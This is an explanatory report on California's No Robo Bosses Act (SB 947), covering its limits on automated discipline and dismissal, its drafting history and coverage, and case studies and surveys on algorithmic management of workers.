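# California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947): limits on automated discipline and dismissal

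## What the law does and how to read it

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision and must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, but it does not become operative until 1 July 2027.

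State senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill. It was one of four workplace technology laws Newsom signed that day, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The other three cover AI-related information in mass-layoff notices, surveillance that infers emotions or collects nervous-system data, and surveillance in workplace bathrooms. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) dates Newsom's veto of a broader bill, SB 7, to October 2025. No other US state had a ban on sole reliance as SB 947 awaited signature, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), a survey by lawyers at the firm DLA Piper.

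### Automated decision systems and at-will employment

An automated decision system (ADS) is software that reduces data about people to a score, label or recommendation, which then informs or replaces a person's decision about them. In *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of a June draft, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described such systems as typically predictive artificial intelligence. The definition in the signed law also covers software based on ordinary statistics or data analytics. A program that ranks warehouse staff by speed could therefore count, even if an engineer wouldn't call any part of it AI. "ADS output" is the law's term for anything the system generates, from a raw prediction to a finished decision.

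SB 947 limits at-will employment, the default across the United States. Section 2922 of California's Labor Code, reprinted in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024), allows a job with no specified term to be ended "at the will of either party on notice to the other". An employer can dismiss an at-will employee without a good reason, but not for a forbidden one, such as discrimination.

The California Supreme Court's *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000) shows how little procedure the default of at-will employment requires. John Guz had worked for Bechtel, an engineering and construction group, since 1971. The company closed his six-person unit, laid him off at 49 and ended his employment in June 1993. Guz argued, among other things, that the duty of good faith, which the law reads into every contract, required Bechtel to follow its own termination policies even for at-will employees. Under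 those policies, he argued, employees should get a chance to improve first, an objective ranking against colleagues and real consideration for other vacancies.

The court rejected that argument. It held that at-will employment is "subject to no procedure except the statutory requirement of notice". An employer may act "peremptorily, arbitrarily, or inconsistently", and owes no prior warning, fair procedure or objective evaluation unless the two sides have agreed on one, explicitly or implicitly. The court accepted that Bechtel's written personnel policies might have become terms of Guz's contract, and it sent part of the case back to the lower court on that basis. Without an agreement, protection had to come from some other law, such as the ban on age discrimination.

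SB 947 adds procedural requirements for dismissals based mainly on software, which California's at-will rule previously lacked. It does not require an employer to have good cause. A manager who dismisses an at-will employee on a whim, without using software, has no obligations to that employee under SB 947. If the manager instead relies mainly on a software-generated score, the manager must have someone check the decision first and must provide a notice afterwards. If the check fails, the employer may not use the output, but the section that sets out the check does not prevent the employer from dismissing the person on another lawful ground, or for no reason.

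### Three degrees of reliance

An employer's duties depend on how much weight it gives the system. For example, a call centre might use software that scores each agent weekly and recommends keeping, warning or dismissing them.

In the simplest case, the system's recommendation to dismiss goes straight to the payroll department, and the agent is dismissed before anyone has considered it. The law forbids this because the employer has relied solely on the system. Sending a notice afterwards would not cure the breach.

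Now put a manager in the loop, who reads the score and dismisses the agent mainly because of it. This is primary reliance. The law allows it, on conditions that follow in order:

1. The employer directs a human to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files or the agent's actual work.
2. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
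3. If the decision stands, the agent receives a written "postuse notice" at the same time as the news. It discloses the primary reliance and the human review, and gives a human contact.
4. If the agent asks, the employer must describe the agent's own data that the system used.

Finally, suppose a customer complains of abuse. The manager listens to the recording, interviews the agent, also glances at the software's weekly score, and decides on dismissal. The employer does not owe the review, the notice or the description, because each of those duties applies only where the employer "primarily" relied on or used the system, and here the software played a lesser part. No provision expressly creates this third tier, but it follows from the limit in each duty.

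A few rules apply no matter how much an employer relies on an ADS. For example, an employer may not use one to infer an employee's protected status under the state's civil rights law, whether or not it dismisses the employee. The law doesn't define "solely" or "primarily", so the boundaries between the tiers of reliance are not fully settled.

### A map of sections 1520 to 1526.7

SB 947 adds Part 5.5.5, "Automated Decision Systems in the Workplace", to Division 2 of the Labor Code. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, reprints the whole act, which is about 2,200 words long including its official summary. The section numbering skips 1521, 1523 and 1525, but no text is missing.

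- **Section 1520, definitions:** the meaning of "ADS", "ADS output", "employer", "employee" and a few related terms.
- **Section 1522, employer duties:** the banned uses, the ban on sole reliance, the duty to corroborate and the employee's right to a description of the data.
- **Section 1524, notice:** when and how the employer delivers the postuse notice, and what goes in it.
- **Sections 1526 and 1526.1, enforcement:** a ban on retaliation, the powers of the enforcers, the burden of proof and a civil penalty of $500 per violation.
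- **Sections 1526.2 to 1526.4, other rules:** how the part fits with local ordinances, other state notice requirements and privacy regulations.
- **Sections 1526.5 and 1526.6, exemptions:** certain union contracts that waive the part, and certain federally governed work on aircraft, defence, national security and space.
- **Section 1526.7, operative date:** 1 July 2027.

Two other clauses of the act are outside the Labor Code. One applies the act's Labor Code provisions to all cities, including charter cities, which otherwise run many of their own affairs. The other keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down part of it.

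The enforcement sections mention the Labor Commissioner more than any other official. The governor appoints the commissioner, who heads the Division of Labor Standards Enforcement. The division's staff rule on claims for unpaid wages, investigate complaints of retaliation and enforce labour law in the field, and its lawyers take cases to court, according to *About DLSE* by the California Labor Commissioner's Office. Under SB 947, the commissioner may investigate an alleged violation, order temporary relief during the inquiry, issue a citation or file a civil action. Public prosecutors may also enforce the act.

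### Bill versions and the chaptered text

SB 947 has several versions with different contents. A bill is a proposed law, and legislators can rewrite it until both houses have passed the same wording. Clerks then "enroll" it, meaning they proofread it again and send it to the governor. McNerney introduced SB 947 on 2 February 2026, and LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026), a dated log of the bill's progress, records eight rounds of amendment between 26 March and 21 August. Including the original, there are nine versions before the enrolled one.

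After the governor signs a bill, the Secretary of State files it and gives it a chapter number, in order of receipt. SB 947 is Chapter 859 of the Statutes of 2026. (The new part of the Labor Code also has four internal chapters, unrelated to that number.) The signed and numbered copy is known as the chaptered text. According to the California Secretary of State, it alone "is the official record and law of the State". The state publishes it online alongside every superseded version, as the California Legislature's *A Guide for Accessing* sets out, so readers have to check which version they have open.

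The differences are large enough to mislead. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) carries the official summaries of the successive versions with the deletions and insertions run together, and they show how much moved in the last round alone:

- The protected person changed from a "worker" to an "employee".
- "Deactivation", the cutting off of a worker's access to an app or platform that supplies the work, dropped out of the decisions that the summary lists.
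- A right to a copy of the last 12 months of one's data shrank to a right to a description of it.
- The commissioner's duty to enforce the law became a power to do so.

An earlier amendment in the Assembly had already removed a worker's right to sue for damages. The word "deactivation", left over from an earlier version, appears once in the chaptered text, in the clause on the burden of proof.

Many accounts of SB 947 therefore accurately describe text that never became law. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, dates from 11 February, nine days after the bill's introduction. Official papers also become outdated. In *SB 947* (2026), the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement analysed the text of 26 March for a hearing in April, and listed deactivation among the decisions the bill would govern. Both documents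 are useful for tracing the bill's history, but they are not safe guides to anyone's present duties.

Summaries dated after 30 September can also be wrong. GovBuddy reprints the law correctly, but the summary above the reprint, marked as verified on 2 October, contains three errors. It states that the ban depends on the worker's consent, which appears nowhere in the act. It states that employers must give notice before they use a system for discipline, but the act requires notice with the decision. It also states that workers can sue for damages, which appears to be left over from the spring versions of the bill.

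Section 1522 lets the human reviewer rely on either information from outside the system or a check against the system's own data, which is a much lighter task. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), a consultancy's note of 27 October, tells employers that the reviewer must use outside information. The notice to an affected employee only has to mention the right to a description of the employee's data, and the employee has to ask for the description itself. Bot Mutiny, passing on a report by the broadcaster CNBC, instead lists the description among the things that the employee must receive.

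Shorter accounts of the act mislead by leaving things out. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, summarizes the act as a ban on "only relying on AI" for discipline and termination. That is correct for the top tier, but it omits primary reliance, to which nearly all of the act's procedures apply, and it refers only to AI when the act covers the wider category of automated decision systems.

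The Legislative Counsel's Digest, the summary printed at the head of the chaptered bill, needs to be read with care because its wording differs from that of section 1522. The legislature's own lawyers write the digest to explain how a bill changes existing law, and the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines it as a summary of the bill's effect. The digest of SB 947 refers to a description of the employee's data "primarily used by an ADS". In section 1522, "primarily" describes how the employer used the system. Once that test is met, the description covers all the data "used by the ADS". An employer working from the digest could conclude that it may leave out minor inputs, which the section does not support.

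California statutes have both an effective date and an operative date. Capitol Weekly's *Effective versus operative dates of statutes* explains that the effective date is the day a law goes on the books, by default 1 January of the year after enactment, and the operative date is the day its requirements begin to apply, which the legislature may set later. By default, SB 947 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but neither section 1522 nor any other section of the part applies to employers until 1 July 2027. Summaries that say the law "goes into effect" on 1 July 2027 are referring to the operative date.

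## How software comes to discipline and dismiss workers

An employer that uses software to discipline workers needs a record of what they do, a program that turns the record into a score or a flag, a rule for which scores or flags call for action, and a way to carry it out. Mistakes can enter at each step, and each step relies on the previous step's result without checking it.

### From data to dismissal

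Employers collect data on workers from sensors, software logs and customers. Trucking companies fit cabs with devices that track speed, location and whether the driver is watching the road, according to *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026). Call centres use software to monitor the tone and content of conversations, and office employers log keystrokes and which applications are open. Warehouse scanners record when a worker handles an item. Delivery apps collect customer ratings and ask couriers for selfies to compare with a stored photo.

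This kind of data is incomplete. A scanner registers nothing while a worker clears up a spill or helps a colleague lift a crate, so the worker appears idle. When a restaurant forgets part of an order and the customer gives one star, the courier's rating drops for the restaurant's mistake. Records can also be wrong, or missing because nobody entered them.

A program may then simply calculate items per hour from the record and compare the result with a target, or it may use a statistical model to predict what a worker will do. In its June 2026 analysis of SB 947, the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment quoted a list of such predictions from the UC Berkeley Labor Center. They include the probability that someone will quit, struggle with performance, join a union, pose a safety risk or become pregnant.

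Predictions are open to errors that a simple rate, such as boxes moved per hour, avoids. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7* (2025), an analysis of the bill that Newsom later vetoed, lists unrepresentative or biased training data, inferences that nobody can follow, and a failure to account for the complexity of human behaviour. Its examples come from hiring, where researchers found that applicants could sway some video-interview tools by putting on glasses or changing the background of the room. A simple rate can be accurate and still unfair, because a worker who handles the heaviest boxes will move fewer of them.

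Someone then sets the threshold for discipline, deciding that a rate below the target, a rating below a certain average or a second failed identity check calls for a warning or worse. If the rule is to warn the slowest 5% each week, some workers will be warned however well everyone works. Errors also add up when checks are frequent. If a face check wrongly rejects the right person once in 100 attempts, and a courier takes it 43 times, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection is 1 − 0.99⁴³, or about 35%. If the platform acts only on a second failure, the chance of wrongful action falls to about 7%, assuming each failure is independent of the last. But if the software has trouble with one courier's face, or the courier works nights and takes dark photos, the same person will fail repeatedly, and waiting for a second failure protects that courier much less.

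Finally, the system may pass the score to a manager, who decides what to do. It may instead draft a warning that the manager only has to approve. The outcome then depends on how closely the manager checks it, which researchers have tested in experiments. Or the system may issue the decision itself and switch off the worker's access. When one instruction triggers others in the building's locks, payroll and computer accounts, a mistake becomes hard to undo, even for people who recognize it.

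### Ibrahim Diallo's lapsed contract

According to a BBC report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer in California, lost three weeks' pay because of a dismissal that neither his manager nor the director could stop. Diallo was eight months into a three-year contract when he came back from lunch and had to wait ten minutes for a colleague to let him into the office. His recruiter told him she had received an email saying his contract was over and promised to sort it out. The next day he could not log in to any system except his Linux machine. After lunch, two people arrived at his desk with emailed instructions to escort him out.

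The blog post *HAL has entered the building* (2018) quotes Diallo's later description of the mechanism. Each completed order triggered the next. After the system disabled his key card, it emailed security about recently dismissed employees. Further orders closed his Windows account and his account on Jira, a program for tracking software work. Increasingly senior people exchanged emails about him for three weeks before they found the cause.

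Diallo lost his job because his contract was not renewed. A larger company had bought his employer around the time he joined and laid off his manager, who was to keep working from home as a contractor during the changeover. Diallo supposed that the manager, shocked and frustrated, did little work after that. iTWire's *Sacked by AI, tech worker found humans could do nothing* quotes him as saying that the neglected tasks included renewing Diallo's contract in the new system. The system treated the contract as expired and closed everything attached to it. Diallo got his job back but not his pay for the missing weeks, and he later left for another job, according to BusinessCloud.

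*This man was fired by a computer*, in The Conversation, disputes the common description of the case as a dismissal by AI. It argues that the software could not learn from data or recognize grounds for dismissal, and that a human error had set off an old-fashioned, badly designed system. That fits the facts Diallo gave. Nothing had assessed his work, so the failure lay entirely in the record and the chain of orders. It is doubtful whether software that only acts on an expiry date, without scoring or classifying anyone, would be an ADS under SB 947. Still, the case, which rests on Diallo's own account, is good evidence that a manager's presence helps little when the manager cannot reverse an order.

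### The Uber Eats courier

Pa Edrissa Manjang's case is more disputed, but it is better documented because it went to a British employment tribunal. The Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd and Others* (2022) sets out the events as he claimed them. Manjang, who is Black and of African descent, began delivering for Uber Eats in November 2019. On the evening of 30 April 2021, the company emailed him that it was suspending him permanently for sharing his account. Less than three hours later, another message told him that he had failed a face check. He replied that the algorithm appeared to be racist. The next morning the company repeated its decision, citing continued mismatches. He asked for a human to look at the photos, and an agent named Ken wrote back that the decision stood.

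Uber gave the tribunal a different explanation. Its couriers could choose between a computer check and a human one. If the computer rejected a selfie, three people reviewed it. In a human check, the courier failed if at least two of three reviewers saw no match. Manjang took 43 checks between September 2020 and late April 2021. He passed all 36 computer checks and six of the seven human ones, failing once on 1 December 2020. Uber asked him to register a substitute, in case someone else had been working for him. He did not, and the company recorded a first failure.

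Uber said that on 28 and 29 April 2021 its systems detected four login attempts at times and places that suggested more than one person was using Manjang's account. By Uber's explanation, the face software had worked, human reviewers had made the mistake, and a separate automatic flag, raised by the login attempts, had triggered the deactivation. Uber later recovered the December selfie and found that it was dark but probably did show him.

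Uber also conceded that its appeal process had failed. Staff sent Manjang's complaint to a support team instead of the independent reviewers, and the support team had no access to the face-check records and sent standard replies. Ken had told him the company had reviewed the account, but Uber could not establish what review, if any, had taken place. It restored his access on 16 September 2021, four and a half months after the suspension, but did not message him to say so.

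No tribunal decided which account was true. After a hearing in May 2022, the judge refused Uber's request to throw out the claims. Biometric Update's *Uber Eats driver to amend lawsuit alleging racial bias* quotes a later ruling that referred to "some inconsistency in the explanation given to the claimant at the time". The parties settled in March 2024, before a 17-day hearing due that November. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) helped pay for the case. In the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, its chairwoman objected that Manjang had no clear and effective way to challenge the technology.

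Uber paid the driver without admitting liability, according to EHRC's *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*, a set of slides for lawyers. In a statement printed in theHRDIRECTOR's *Uber Eats driver receives payout discriminatory AI facial recognition checks*, the company maintained that automated face verification was not why he lost access. The settlement left open whether the software was racially biased, as the law firm BCLP points out in *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024). Senator McNerney nonetheless treated the bias as established fact in his examples for SB 947, stating that Uber Eats "used ethnically-biased facial recognition technology", according to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment.

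The failures Uber admitted are enough to make the case important. A worker lost his income over a flag nobody explained to him, and the people who answered his messages could not see the evidence. SB 947 would probably not help a courier in his position, because it covers only employees.

### Quotas at Amazon

In a warehouse, the usual threshold for discipline is a quota, which SB 7 defined as a standard of speed or output that an employee must meet within a set time or risk punishment. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, told the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment that Amazon had relied on algorithms to set speed quotas that forced warehouse workers to skip bathroom breaks and bypass safety measures.

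Independent evidence on Amazon covers work speed and injuries better than it covers discipline. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) reviews several investigations. The Washington Post found that Amazon's warehouse staff suffered substantially more injuries than staff at other warehousing companies, and that electronic monitoring of productivity might explain part of the gap. A survey of nearly 1,500 front-line Amazon workers at more than 400 sites, by Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago, found high rates of injury, a sense among workers of having to work faster than was safe, and closer monitoring than in other jobs. Washington state's labour inspectors cited Amazon for making people work at unsafe speeds, but a judge cleared the company of those citations in 2024.

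Hertel-Fernandez found a similar pattern outside Amazon. In a national survey, 46% of workers whose employers tracked their productivity electronically "all the time" said they had to work faster than was healthy or safe, against 15% of those whose employers never did. Among workers who strongly agreed that their employer used the monitoring to discipline people, 57% said they worked too fast, against 14% of those who strongly disagreed. These are correlations, though they persisted after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for industry, occupation and other characteristics. They suggest that a threshold changes how people work well before anyone loses a job. The figures don't show how many people a quota system has warned or dismissed, or how often a supervisor stepped in.

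The reports that software dismisses people at Amazon are more direct for delivery drivers. In June 2021 Bloomberg investigated Amazon Flex, a programme in which drivers deliver parcels in their own cars. Nardelli, a computer scientist in Rome, circulated a summary of the article. One source told Bloomberg that the algorithms made no allowance for human nature and set good drivers up to fail. A former manager said the company knew the software would make errors but thought dealing with them was an unnecessary expense as long as drivers were easy to replace. Former insiders may have grievances, and their remarks do not establish an error rate. The manager's account is still plausible, because when a company dismisses a good driver by mistake, the driver loses more than the company does.

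### Surveys of monitoring and automated management

Several large surveys measure how common the earlier steps are, though they cover different people and topics. Apart from Hertel-Fernandez's 2024 national survey, the most useful are the American Job Quality Survey, a joint project of researchers, two non-profit groups and the polling company Gallup; a California survey that Mac, Yelin and colleagues analysed in *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*; and the survey in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries.

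| Survey | Respondents and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hertel-Fernandez, national survey | 1,273 US workers from YouGov's online panel, July 2024; margin of error 3.3 points | "how regularly are your schedules or tasks assigned automatically?" | 40% said all or some of the time |
| American Job Quality Survey, as reported by Hertel-Fernandez | 18,429 US adults who had worked in the past week, January–February 2025 | How much the employer uses technology to monitor work performance | 12% "a lot", 14% "some", 16% "a little", 40% none, 17% not sure |
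| Mac and colleagues | 4,014 Californians aged 18 to 70, from a random sample of mobile phones, November 2022–May 2023 | Whether the employer "keeps track of how quickly I am working" | 38% agreed, 15% of them strongly counted among all workers |
| OECD | Over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries | Whether the firm has any of 15 kinds of software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers | 90% in the United States, 79% on average in four European countries, 40% in Japan |

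The 40% figure in the legislative papers on SB 947 counts workers who said that a computer assigns their shifts (34%) or their tasks (32%), with a large overlap between the two groups. It would include a café worker whose shifts come from a scheduling app. The figure does not cover warnings or dismissals.

McNerney also cited the same survey's finding that 63% of Black and 52% of Latino workers reported automated management, compared with 35% of White workers. For automated scheduling alone, Hertel-Fernandez gives 52%, 46% and 30%, respectively. The explanation offered is that Black and Hispanic people more often work in the occupations and industries that use these systems. The survey had 1,273 respondents, so the figures for each group are less precise than the overall figure, but the gap between Black and White workers is wide.

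Monitoring is more common than automated management. In the national survey, 68% of workers reported at least one form of monitoring, with 45% reporting cameras, 37% productivity tracking and 27% location tracking. When Hertel-Fernandez asked those who reported monitoring what they thought it was for, 42% agreed that it protected health and safety, and 31% that it served to discipline workers. The question about discipline is the closest the survey comes to the subject of SB 947, but it measures only what workers believe. They may not know about software that runs in the background, or may suspect software that does not exist.

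The California figures need similar caution because the statement about work speed does not mention technology, so it also covers timing by a supervisor with a stopwatch. Mac and colleagues also found that 24% of workers feared losing their jobs if they worked too slowly or took a break. Among people who get work through an app, 59% said that someone tracked their speed and 34% had that fear, compared with 27% and 17% of workers in permanent, full-time, daytime jobs.

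The two sources differ on whether union members are monitored more. In the national survey, 85% of unionized workers reported monitoring, compared with 64% of others, but Mac and colleagues found no difference between members and non-members in whether their speed was tracked. Union members may just be more aware of monitoring, since some contracts require employers to disclose it. In early 2025 Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 union members and found that 38% knew of at least one contract clause on automated management or surveillance, while nearly half did not know enough about their contract to say.

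The OECD's 90% is much higher than the workers' figures partly because it includes any firm with at least one tool, even if the tool does not involve AI or affect every employee. Across all six countries, 14% of managers said their firms had software to sanction poor performance, compared with 23% for software to reward good performance. The American share is probably higher, since US firms reported heavy use of every category of tool. But the OECD also counts tools that only partly automate a manager's task, so a firm with sanctioning software may still leave each decision to a person.

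### Evidence that software makes the decision

None of these surveys measures fully automated dismissal, and their samples are poorly suited to it. The national survey covered people who were employed or temporarily laid off, and the American Job Quality Survey covered people who had worked in the past week, so both excluded anyone who had been dismissed by software and had not found another job. The main figures on the decision to dismiss come from polls of managers by companies that offer résumé help.

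The union federation told legislators that 60% of managers use AI for critical decisions about workers, and that 20% of those let AI make final decisions without human input. Both figures come from Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*. The company commissioned an online poll of 1,342 US managers through Pollfish, starting on 24 June 2025. Respondents had to be at least 25, have at least an associate degree and a household income of at least $75,000, and directly manage people at a company with more than 11 employees.

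The 60% figure comes from multiplying two others. About 65% of the managers used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about the people who reported to them, which makes 61% of the sample. Of this group, 5% said they let AI decide without human input "all the time" and 16% said "often", which together make up about 13% of all the managers polled. Another 24% of the group did so sometimes.

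Nearly all the managers who used AI on their teams used it to write training materials or development plans, while 64% used it in decisions to dismiss. Resume Builder does not break down the answers about human input by type of decision, so a manager who answered "often" could have been letting a chatbot settle only the contents of a training course. Nearly all these managers also said they would step in if they disagreed with a recommendation, which implies that they read the recommendations.

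Among managers in the Resume Builder poll who used AI, 53% relied mainly on ChatGPT, 29% on Microsoft's Copilot and 16% on Google's Gemini. These are general assistants that a manager consults by typing a question, unlike a warehouse system that issues warnings by itself. The employment-law blog Law and the Workplace, in *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), said managers may be using AI more than their employers realize, "If a recent survey is to be believed". However, a majority of the managers polled said their company encouraged them to use AI in managing people.

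An online poll of this kind can show that a practice exists and that some managers will admit to it, but it is weak evidence of how common the practice is. People choose to join such panels and to answer, the company's note on method doesn't mention weighting the results to match the population of managers, and nobody checked the answers against personnel records. The share of managers who report a practice also can't be treated as a share of dismissals, because some managers dismiss many people and others none.

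A second poll, by ResumeTemplates.com, shows how much the results depend on which managers are surveyed. *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) reports on 1,000 US managers at firms with more than 500 employees, surveyed through Pollfish in July 2026. The poll included only managers who already used AI to help make decisions about their staff. Of these, 59% used it to help decide layoffs and 58% to help decide firings. Forty-three percent had let it make a layoff decision without human review at least occasionally, including 17% who did so often or always.

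Those figures cannot show growth since 2025, because the second poll excluded everyone who did not use AI for the purpose. Its question was more specific, though, because it mentioned layoffs and the absence of review. If even some of the 43% answered accurately, some large American employers have already dismissed people in the way that SB 947 forbids. Neither company reported on AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps without a prompt for each, so the polls do not measure how much personnel work runs without a manager operating the software.

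## Which systems, employers and workers are covered

SB 947 can cover both a manager's use of a chatbot to ask about an employee and a warehouse program that issues warnings by itself. Its duties on discipline and dismissal apply only if the software is an automated decision system (ADS), the organization is an employer, the affected person is an employee, and the decision is to discipline or terminate.

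### The definition of an automated decision system

Under section 1520, an ADS must be a computational process based on artificial intelligence, machine learning, data analytics or statistical modelling. Of these terms, the act defines only artificial intelligence, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The broadest term is "data analytics", which in ordinary usage includes calculating averages and trends from records, so software can meet this part of the definition without learning or predicting anything.

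The process must issue "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. A call-centre agent's score of 62 out of 100 counts, but the week of recorded calls used to produce it does not.

Someone must then use the output "to assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking", meaning decisions in which a person has a real choice. "Assist" has no threshold, so a tool that supplies one consideration among ten qualifies. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring and promotion software, has a nearly identical definition, but the text on intro.nyc covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" judgment. Under the city's rules, as the law firm Perkins Coie summarizes them, the output must be the only factor, count for more than any other criterion, or overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. SB 947 sets a similar limit at a later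 stage, where it requires the review and the notice only for decisions that rely "primarily" on an ADS.

Finally, the process must "materially impact" people. A dismissal clearly does, but the act does not define the phrase, so an employer might argue that software used only for verbal reminders does not qualify.

The legislature took this wording from an existing section of the Government Code, under which the state's Department of Technology keeps an inventory of systems in state agencies. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that section also defines "high-risk" systems, which limits the inventory to software used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. SB 947 uses only the broad definition and limits its main duties by type of decision.

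The act excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, identity and access management tools, calculators, databases, datasets and other compilations of data. Most of these would fall outside the definition anyway. A firewall, for example, doesn't help a manager make decisions about employees. The exclusion for identity and access management tools is the most likely to cause disputes. These tools check who someone is and control which doors, accounts and files that person can open.

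### Four borderline tools

**A spreadsheet formula.** Not every spreadsheet is an ADS, even though California's exclusions, unlike New York's, don't mention spreadsheets. A sheet that lists absences is a compilation of data, and a cell that adds them up acts as a calculator. But suppose a personnel department combines lateness, sales and complaints into a score and colours the lowest 5% red. If an analyst chose the weights by finding which past records predicted poor performance, the formula comes from statistical modelling and is very likely an ADS. If a manager made the weights up, the employer can fairly argue that the formula is only arithmetic.

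WorkTime monitors office computers, ranks staff by productivity and distraction, and displays the results on leaderboards or managers' dashboards, according to a UC Berkeley Labor Center description quoted by the privacy committee. The ranking is simplified output, and the product becomes an automated decision system (ADS) once a manager uses the ranking to help decide whom to discipline. A screen that shows only login times is closer to a database. Many products have both kinds of screen, so whether a product counts as an ADS may depend on which one the manager used.

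The act's definition of an automated decision system (ADS) can cover generative AI, such as chatbots, as well as predictive AI. If a manager pastes six months of notes about an employee into a chatbot and asks whether to dismiss them, the answer "yes" is a recommendation, even if it comes with reasons. An employer can therefore be using an ADS without having bought one or knowing about it. A manager who has already decided and wants help wording the letter is not using the chatbot to make the decision. A request to summarize the notes is harder to place. The act lists scores, classifications and recommendations only as examples, so a summary might also count, and one that omits the employee's explanation could sway the outcome as much as a recommendation.

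Software that logs a worker in by comparing a selfie with a stored photo is an identity and access management tool, so the act excludes it. The position is less clear if the employer treats failed matches as evidence of misconduct and dismisses people over them. The employer can argue that the act excludes this type of tool however the employer uses the results. The employee can answer that the definition depends on what a process "is used" for, and that a tool used to decide on dismissals does more than manage access. The employee's argument fits the purpose of the law better, but the exclusion has no qualifying words. The case for excluding separate software that searches login times and locations for signs of fraud is weaker.

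### Who counts as an employer

The act sets no minimum number of workers, so it covers private employers of any size (*Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*, a 2026 client note from the employment law firm CDF Labor Law). For example, a café with four workers that uses an app to choose which of them to dismiss has the same duties as Amazon.

Public employers include all branches of state government, cities, counties, school districts, transit districts, community colleges and the California State University. The act covers the University of California only "upon agreement by the regents", its governing board, because the state constitution gives the regents wide powers of self-government. The list does not include federal agencies.

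An employer is anyone who employs a person or controls that person's wages, hours or working conditions, "directly or indirectly, or through an agent". The definition also names labour contractors, including those who recruit farm workers and foreign workers. If a warehouse's software flags an agency temp as slow, the warehouse tells the agency, and the agency dismisses the temp, both companies could be employers. The act does not specify which of them must arrange the review or send the notice. A vendor that only sells the scoring software would not normally control anyone's working conditions, so the duties remain with its customer. CDF Labor Law therefore advises employers to check whether their contracts with vendors give them the data access and support they need.

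### Employees, contractors and gig workers

The Act defines an employee as "any person employed by an employer" and uses an old definition from wage law for employ, "to engage, suffer, or permit to work". "Suffer" means "tolerate", so a business that knows someone is working for it and does nothing to stop them may be employing them. Part-time, temporary and probationary staff all count as employees, but job applicants do not, because nobody has engaged them yet.

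The bill protected a wider group until the last round of amendments. The June version analysed by the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment covered any "worker", including an independent contractor providing service "to, or through, a business". The word "through" fits gig platforms, whose drivers serve customers through an app. An employer could also be someone who controlled "access to work or job opportunities", as a platform does when it deactivates a driver. The chaptered text has neither phrase. A June summary on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, correctly listed gig platforms as subject to the bill at that time, but it is not a reliable guide to the signed law.

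A company cannot avoid SB 947 just by calling its staff contractors. California's ABC test is the standard for most employers, as JD Supra's *California’s 2024-2025 Legislative Session Closes with a Host of New Employment Laws* notes. The California Supreme Court adopted the test in *Dynamex* (2018), and the legislature later wrote it into section 2775 of the Labor Code, where it applies to the whole code and so to SB 947. A person who works for pay is an employee unless the hiring business proves all three of the following:

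- **A:** The worker is free from the business's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- **B:** The work is outside the usual course of the business.
- **C:** The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

A plumber who fixes a leak in a dress shop is usually a contractor, but someone who sews dresses at home for a dress manufacturer is usually an employee, because sewing dresses is the manufacturer's business. The legislature exempted a long list of occupations and business arrangements, and an older test with more factors generally applies to them.

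Ride and food-delivery apps such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash would find part B hard to pass, since driving is central to what they sell. But Proposition 22, which Californians approved in November 2020, makes an app-based driver an independent contractor, regardless of any other state law, if the company does not set the driver's hours, require the driver to accept particular jobs, or stop the driver from working for competitors or in another occupation. The California Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to this rule in *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024).

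A driver who meets those conditions is not an employee, and a platform that deactivates the driver based solely on software output does not breach the ban on sole reliance. Proposition 22 separately requires companies to provide an appeals process and to end a driver's contract only on a ground specified in the contract. It does not require a human to check the software's output before the company acts.

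Rideshare drivers may also be able to bargain for a contract that requires human review of deactivations. A 2025 law, AB 1340, gives over 800,000 drivers the right to unionize and negotiate over pay, benefits and working conditions, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). They remain independent contractors, as the law firm Husch Blackwell explains. AB 1340 does not cover couriers who only deliver food.

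Proposition 22 covers only driving and delivery, so the ABC test still applies to other gig workers. Senator McNerney gave the labour committee the example of nurses who find shifts through apps such as ShiftKey. If the company behind such an app could not prove all three parts of the test, its nurses would be employees and SB 947 would protect them from automated dismissal. But they would first have to win a dispute over their status, which would take time and money even though the company bears the burden of proof.

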